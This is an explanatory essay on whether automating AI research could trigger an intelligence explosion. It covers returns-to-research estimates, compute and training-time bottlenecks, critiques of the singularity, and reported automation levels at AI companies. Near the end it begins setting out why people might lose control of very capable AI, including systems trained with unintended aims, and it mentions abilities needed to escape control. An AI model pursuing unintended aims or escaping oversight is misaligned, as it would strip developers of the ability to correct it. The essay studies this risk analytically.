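Forecasters have made this mistake before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, writing a month before that date, note that the population is still finite.

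Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI's improvement to become infinite, as the curve implies. He compares the curve to exponential growth, which often accurately describes the early part of a process that later levels off at some limit. If AI improved by many orders of magnitude before levelling off, the curve would have described most of that improvement well, even if it had fitted for only a short time.

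That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it gives little support to the figure of 17 months, because only the early part of the curve can be trusted and the tenfold acceleration comes near the end. In this equation, growth always reaches ten times its starting rate when 90% of the time to infinity has passed. Halfway there, after nine and a half months, growth is only twice as fast as at the start, and *A* is about six times its original value.

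The date also depends on what "4.5 months" means. Chan and colleagues use it as the length of the first doubling. Li and colleagues also try using it to describe the growth rate on the first day. Because growth is already accelerating, the first doubling then takes only 3.94 months, and the model reaches infinity after 16.65 months, slightly before progress in Chan and colleagues' model becomes ten times faster. Li and colleagues later replaced the smooth curve with separate discoveries that arrive at random. This left the threshold at *r* = 1 but turned the single date into a spread of possible dates.

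### How well anyone knows *r*

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from history. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both grew by 50% a year, *r* would be 1, and if quality grew faster than effort, *r* would be above 1. They took the growth of quality from existing estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance had fallen. To measure effort, they counted the papers published in each field as a rough substitute for the number of researchers.

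Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli lists 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, the field that deals with images. The ranges around these estimates are wide. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which lies entirely above 1. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The evidence is therefore consistent with an explosion in all three fields, but for computer vision and reinforcement learning it is also consistent with a loop that dies out.

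Tadepalli's list also includes an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Ho and Whitfill note that chess has much better data on progress than other fields, because chess programs have ratings going back years, while the other fields have only an average rate of improvement. The central estimate for the best-measured field is below 1, which slightly weakens the case for an explosion, although writing chess programs may not be much like AI research in general.

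A count of papers about language leaves out work in other fields that contributed to language models. For example, these models depend on a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to work on computer vision. A wider count could raise or lower *r*. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including more academic research would reduce the measured growth in total effort, and the same progress would then imply a higher *r*.

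#### The trouble with λ

A λ of 1.40 is clearly wrong. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if every new colleague made all the others more productive. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect".

Ho and Whitfill accept that the value is unrealistic. They explain that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio between them is more reliable. It plausibly is, because a steady trend shows how quality grew relative to effort but not what would have happened if a field had suddenly doubled in size.

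However, that defence covers only *r*. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so estimating it requires both values. If *r* is 1.39 but λ is 1, the highest value that standard theory allows, then β is about 0.72 and progress becomes ten times faster after 23 months instead of 17. With the same *r* and a λ of 0.5, it takes about 44 months. An explosion happens in all three cases, but governments and companies have more than twice as long to react in the last as in the first.

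#### Software or compute?

The historical estimates come from years when AI companies were also buying compute very quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from researchers' ideas. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves a system trained with a lot of compute by a large amount, but one trained with little compute by a fairly small amount. Counting the whole gain as software progress credits researchers with some of what the extra compute did. Chan and colleagues conclude that this probably makes the estimates of *r* too high for a world in which compute stays fixed, which is the world their model describes.

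Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that includes compute. They used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 and treated research effort as about one-third labour and two-thirds compute. Their inputs imply an *r* of about 0.96. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the company had no more compute for experiments, only the labour share would grow. Under the standard formula they use for combining labour and compute, this cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, and all the others also fall below 1.

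This is the most damaging objection to the worked example, though how much it matters depends on how well clever researchers could do with few experiments. Other corrections go the opposite way. Most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after an AI model's main training, such as better ways of using tools, and including them could raise it. A small number of brilliant AI researchers might also contribute more than the worked example's model allows for.

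#### Newer estimates

Tadepalli's recalculation avoids some of these problems by looking mainly at the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. The efficiency of running AI rose at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year in Tadepalli's central estimate, and research staff grew at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

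Tadepalli also drops the assumption of full automation and instead requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough for an explosion to occur. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The more useful finding is that knowing how fast efficiency is actually improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

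Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI now helps to produce the next. They measure capability in points on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies began using AI agents to write code, the gain has been about 9% a point, which is below that threshold but has recently been rising.

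## What could slow or stop the loop

The worked example in which progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months assumes that the returns to research effort stay above 1 and that nothing else runs short. Chan and colleagues list possible shortages of computing power for experiments, data for training, people for the research tasks that AI cannot do, and time. A shortage could prevent progress from accelerating at all. It could also just delay the acceleration, or end it at a level far above today's, and either outcome would do little to ease concerns about losing control.

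### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so they need computing power as well as time to think. A company with millions of automated researchers would have to divide its compute among running those researchers, running their experiments and training the next system. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies often already use much of their compute for experiments.

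Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power ("compute") for experiments. It is the percentage by which buyers shift from one input towards another when the relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can keep making up for fixed compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits total research output, however much labour is added.

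*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this means the companies readily substituted compute for researchers, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58. Fixed compute would then be no obstacle to an explosion, which would depend only on whether *r* exceeds 1.

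A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers may have to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't replace experiments with more researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

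An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case a fixed staff of humans could cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. The same 27 observations therefore either allow for a software explosion or largely rule one out, depending on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models.

They do not claim to know which version is right. The simpler one uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the main models to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it clearly did. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the frontier version most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

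The simpler version is also less secure than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating the price of compute differently gives an elasticity of 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which doesn't rule out a value below 1.

The best reply to the compute objection is that small experiments may be enough. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single gain like this doesn't remove the ceiling, because the number of useful experiments is still fixed. That number would have to keep growing, which could happen if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already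 extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but nobody has shown how far this can go.

Limited compute seems to be the constraint most capable of preventing an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but there is little evidence on whether it would. Even if it did, companies could still buy more chips, and the loop would continue at the pace of chip production. That would be a delay of years, which is perhaps very valuable.

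### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose AI could do nine-tenths of research tasks instantly, but people had to do the rest. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the human staff can move to the remaining tenth and finish it ten times as fast, so research as a whole can speed up tenfold at most. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) applies the same arithmetic to the components of an algorithm and concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.

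The limit is looser if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Tadepalli models this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, *s*. If *h* is the share of tasks that only humans can do, research output cannot exceed its human-only level by more than a factor of

(1/*h*)<sup>1/(1−*s*)</sup>

even with unlimited automated labour. Setting *s* to 0 gives the case of fixed proportions. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

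| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling on research output, *s* = 0 | Ceiling on research output, *s* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | about 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

If AI's share of tasks stopped growing at any of these levels, acceleration would eventually end. If AI keeps learning new tasks, the ceiling keeps rising, and an explosion remains possible even if AI never takes over every task, provided the ceiling rises fast enough. More than one doubling of the ceiling for each doubling of cumulative research effort is enough. Tadepalli estimates about 3.45 doublings, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

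Automation alone won't sustain the loop, because a fixed amount of compute must cover more tasks as AI takes them on. Software efficiency also has to improve quickly, and Tadepalli's estimate for that is only just above 1. Efficiency was weaker than automation in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the tasks left to humans are not the tightest constraint. But Tadepalli infers the pace of automation from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and other kinds of task may hold research up, such as deciding which problem deserves a year's work. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would matter.

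In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a wider loop, in which research sectors such as software and chips help one another, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automated software research completely and research in other sectors by only 5%, and growth became infinite within six years.

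That simulation assumes no human tasks remain in software research, so it cannot show that the loop would continue if some did. Davidson and colleagues deal with bottlenecks separately and find that they don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, though they don't forecast that it will. The model does make it harder to assume that any one shortage would stop the loop, since a loop that includes chips and money has more ways around a shortage than one that runs on software alone, although the broader loop is also likely to be slower.

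### Data

Much of the knowledge in language models comes from text on the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Demonstrations by human experts could also stop being a source of training data, because people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are.

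Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an agent can change training code, run it and measure whether the change helped. In biology, feedback may have to come from experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

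A shortage of data could make the loop's results uneven without stopping it. Ord makes a related point about efficiency, that even unlimited compute might not make a system good at work that has no clean automatic way to score answers. An AI could then be superhuman at designing AI and unimpressive at, say, negotiation. Whether that would make it safer depends on which abilities a system needs to escape control.

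### The time each round takes

A large training run can take three months or more. The equation behind the 17-month example does not include this delay, so in that example each improvement feeds back into research at once.

Suppose software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, as in that example, but the automated workforce could improve only when a new training run finished, once every three months. For progress to be ten times as fast as today, each run would have to produce almost seven doublings, making the new system about a hundred times as efficient as its predecessor. If each run produced one doubling, progress would be only one and a half times as fast as today.

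Developers can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability in a shorter training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

#### Why the rounds have to shrink

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of the loop takes. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if it grows without limit as the rounds continue and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Infinitely many rounds are needed because each adds only a finite amount.

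Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their length approaches zero, but ten rounds take about 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5, and the total grows without limit. Capability then never becomes infinite, however large the improvement in each round. If the rounds shorten fast enough, even small improvements are sufficient.

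Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Solomonoff imagined that AI took over the research behind this trend, so that each doubling also made the researchers twice as fast and halved the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

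Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Time since the start | Speed if doublings keep shortening | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

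The two versions are identical for almost four years. After that, the computers in the second become 16 times faster every year. This is ordinary exponential growth at eight times the initial rate, so the minimum keeps speed from becoming infinite but leaves most of the practical problem.

Growth is eventually exponential here only because each round multiplies speed by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Growth could also be faster than exponential, as in a model by Li and colleagues where a better system provides a larger workforce, which makes the next improvement proportionally bigger. A fixed delay would still prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but with an *r* of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings would eventually grow by about 39% every three months.

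That *r* is the returns to research effort. Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, an exponent, and the two are easy to confuse because both happen to be about 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' figures. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.36, the returns to research effort would still be 1.39, but Ord's *r* would be 1.14.

#### Ord's phases

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are short; an agent may take only seconds to rewrite the software tools around it. But short loops cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and they would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Better methods for a model's main training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

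He describes a path he finds plausible. In phase 0, progress is exponential at the pace of human research. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. In phase 2, the rounds cannot get any shorter, and progress continues exponentially at a much faster rate. In phase 3, progress levels off.

The levelling off could come well before any ultimate limit of intelligence. Ord suggests that neural networks or silicon chips might reach their own limits first, or that weaknesses in the AI that began the process might hold it back. People who expect an all-knowing machine are therefore assuming that the process wouldn't stall at one of these earlier limits. But he warns that even a simple speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

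### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than Chan and colleagues make. He defines the "singularity hypothesis" as the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on it. One defender, the philosopher David Chalmers, discusses a possible machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have not provided any.

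Thorstad gives several examples of ideas becoming harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, he argues, because it comes from the problems themselves.

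Thorstad is right that improvements get harder to find, but the equation behind the loop already includes that difficulty, as β. Chips kept improving through the 18-fold fall in research productivity because companies spent more and more on research. An automated workforce would grow as the software improved, so it might supply the extra labour for much longer than a human one could. It would not supply the factories, and Thorstad notes that a new chip plant already costs billions of dollars. These historical examples are therefore better evidence against endless hardware improvement than against a few years of rapid software improvement.

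Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

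Part of this argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go programs are rated in Elo, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Ord's point doesn't apply to the weather forecasts, though, and Thorstad can still fairly ask those who predict explosive growth to first say what they are measuring.

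Thorstad is most convincing when he responds to Chalmers, who holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports this by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Ord takes intelligence explosions more seriously but agrees that such evidence is limited. He says that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out infinite growth without strong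 assumptions about the shape of the curve.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Thorstad attacks the hypothesis that the loop would produce a godlike machine, and a cap on the loop is enough to defeat that. If software stopped improving at a thousand times today's efficiency, there would be no such machine. But Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration could still happen, since it needs software only roughly 360 times as efficient as now, or about eight and a half doublings. Thorstad himself allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". To rule out the smaller explosion, critics would have to show that something would slow or stop the loop early, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or a long minimum training time.

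### Slow effects outside the laboratory

AI could also improve very quickly inside a company but change the world slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI's effects will spread gradually, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Chan and colleagues partly agree. They say even systems far better than people at most things might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations.

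Slow adoption of AI would give people more time to adapt, but it does little to slow the loop itself. An AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt its new system before using it for its own research. The delay also affects some protective measures more than it affects the threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of a new virus, which copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each patient.

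## How much AI research is already automated

AI companies already use their current systems to help build the next ones, so part of the self-improvement loop exists. It is harder to say how much faster this makes them. Nearly all the data come from the companies, and most of the figures measure activity, such as lines of code, while the argument about runaway AI concerns the rate of progress.

People also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun because they define it differently. Some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which clearly exists. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that develops its successor without people, which no company claims to have. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discuss this disagreement in a 2026 note for METR, a research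 organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to its report *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and edit code on its own. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and is probably a little low because the remaining lines include some that other software generated.

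The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

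METR has doubts about surveys like this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report on weaker models, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. But it criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where people do the work without AI, to AL5, where AI does it without people. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development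 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, which is a reason for caution about the exact percentage.

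The rise may also look steeper than it was, because a scale with a few broad steps can make gradual change look like a jump. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved most of them up to AL4 by August. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index is good evidence that people are handing more of the work to AI, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives.

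OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

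Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent can spend hours going in the wrong direction. OpenAI also used another AI system to classify whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. "Intern" therefore seems about right as a description of them, and Chan and colleagues point out that even OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

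### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress that doesn't come from an AI company. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model may finish them much sooner.

According to Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before.

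METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that are long enough for it to fail. METR has few such tasks left, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. Adding more is slow because each must take a skilled person days to complete. For the strongest models, the chart can therefore no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, which anyone looking for an intelligence explosion would want to know.

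The lower part of the chart also has limits. A 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody checks, although Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80%. And a long task with a clear goal may be easier for an AI than a short one that requires deciding what the goal should be.

### Tests of research ability

Anthropic has tested its models on several parts of AI research, and the clearest gains came where the goal was fixed. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and the new model has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves,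 so they are a poor guide to the speed of real training runs, but the comparison between models and with people is fair.

A second test gave the agents more freedom. Anthropic had them study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

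The third test comes closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated Claude's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because the researcher had chosen badly in all these cases, the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the staff overall. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

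#### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The original researchers then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

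This avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. The agent could not look up the answer, because nobody had published it, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

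The researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished documents. Nine of Kirgis and colleagues' 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The failures were in judgement. One agent studied the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. It planned 42 hours of exploration, got some positive results from the first method it tried, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent studied how to detect a change in the character of the data entering a model designed for tables. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers,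 called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budgets.

Both agents also asked for criticism from AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human experts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

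Harsh grading probably doesn't explain the result, although graders may be too harsh when they know a paper comes from an AI and have their own favourite answer to the question. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. Testing only two questions is a more serious limitation. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

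The results also suggest that the weakness might disappear if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. Developers could then use the reviewers' verdicts to train better AI researchers, much as they use automatic checks in mathematics and programming. This experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers have that ability, because they rejected two bad papers but might have rejected good ones too.

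### Why more code may not mean much faster progress

Suppose a research project spends 30% of its time on writing code, 30% on running experiments and 40% on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes about 74% as long, so the team is about 1.4 times as fast. The shares are invented, but they show how an eightfold increase in code could come with a fairly small increase in progress.

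Anthropic's engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But it also has much more computing power than it had then, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its activity figures.

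Some of the extra work is also less valuable than the work that was already being done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that otherwise would not have happened, so the estimate does not mean that the company is now four years ahead.

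Anthropic answers part of this well, arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between people mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is already good at this work. If it produces most progress, AI's poor judgement about open-ended questions matters less than Kirgis and colleagues' result might suggest. They acknowledge that they don't know how much of the development of leading AI systems depends on open-ended research. This is probably the most important thing to find out, and the companies are best placed to do so.

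Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to estimate progress from activity. Their rough estimate is that the feedback is still too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues also say that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

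Both conclusions are uncertain. In their note for METR, the two economists describe the paper's numbers as "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better methods, which is also what matters most here. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

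### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

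They disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path of steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts, and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

The participants had several explanations for the split. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI and work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have watched the systems improve up close and seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. Each group therefore has some information the other lacks and a reason to be biased.

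The sample can't show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, many of them through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and an AI system sorted the participants into some of them. The reasons people gave are more useful than the numbers. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to recognise good ones. Kirgis and colleagues' agents fit both descriptions a year later, because they did the engineering well but then stuck with weak approaches.

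Several participants would treat longer task horizons as evidence of approaching automation, and one called 40 hours an important milestone. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, a 40-hour horizon is only about one and a third doublings away. METR would need new tasks to confirm that a model had reached it.

#### Forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects in mid-2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved (quoted by akiranin in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*).

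These dates agree more closely than they would if their sources were independent. Clark co-wrote *When AI builds itself* and is also one of Chan's co-authors, as is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The dates also depend heavily on recent trends. A 16-hour horizon in April 2026 would grow to about 36 weeks of full-time work by June 2028 if it kept doubling every four months, but to about five weeks at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

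Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development and that the next few years will bring momentous changes, but that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. It argues that as a company adds agents and computing power, more of the agents' work gets lost or repeated. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are also compatible with this view, because a company whose agents increasingly duplicated each other's work would still report more code and longer running times every month.

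## Why people might lose control of very capable AI

A very capable AI would be no threat to human control if it did what its developers intended and let them correct its mistakes. The third premise of the argument about runaway AI is that it might do neither. The usual case for this premise doesn't assume that machines would become hostile or enjoy power. It has four steps:

1. A very capable system could have almost any aim.
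2. Training may give it aims that its developers did not intend.
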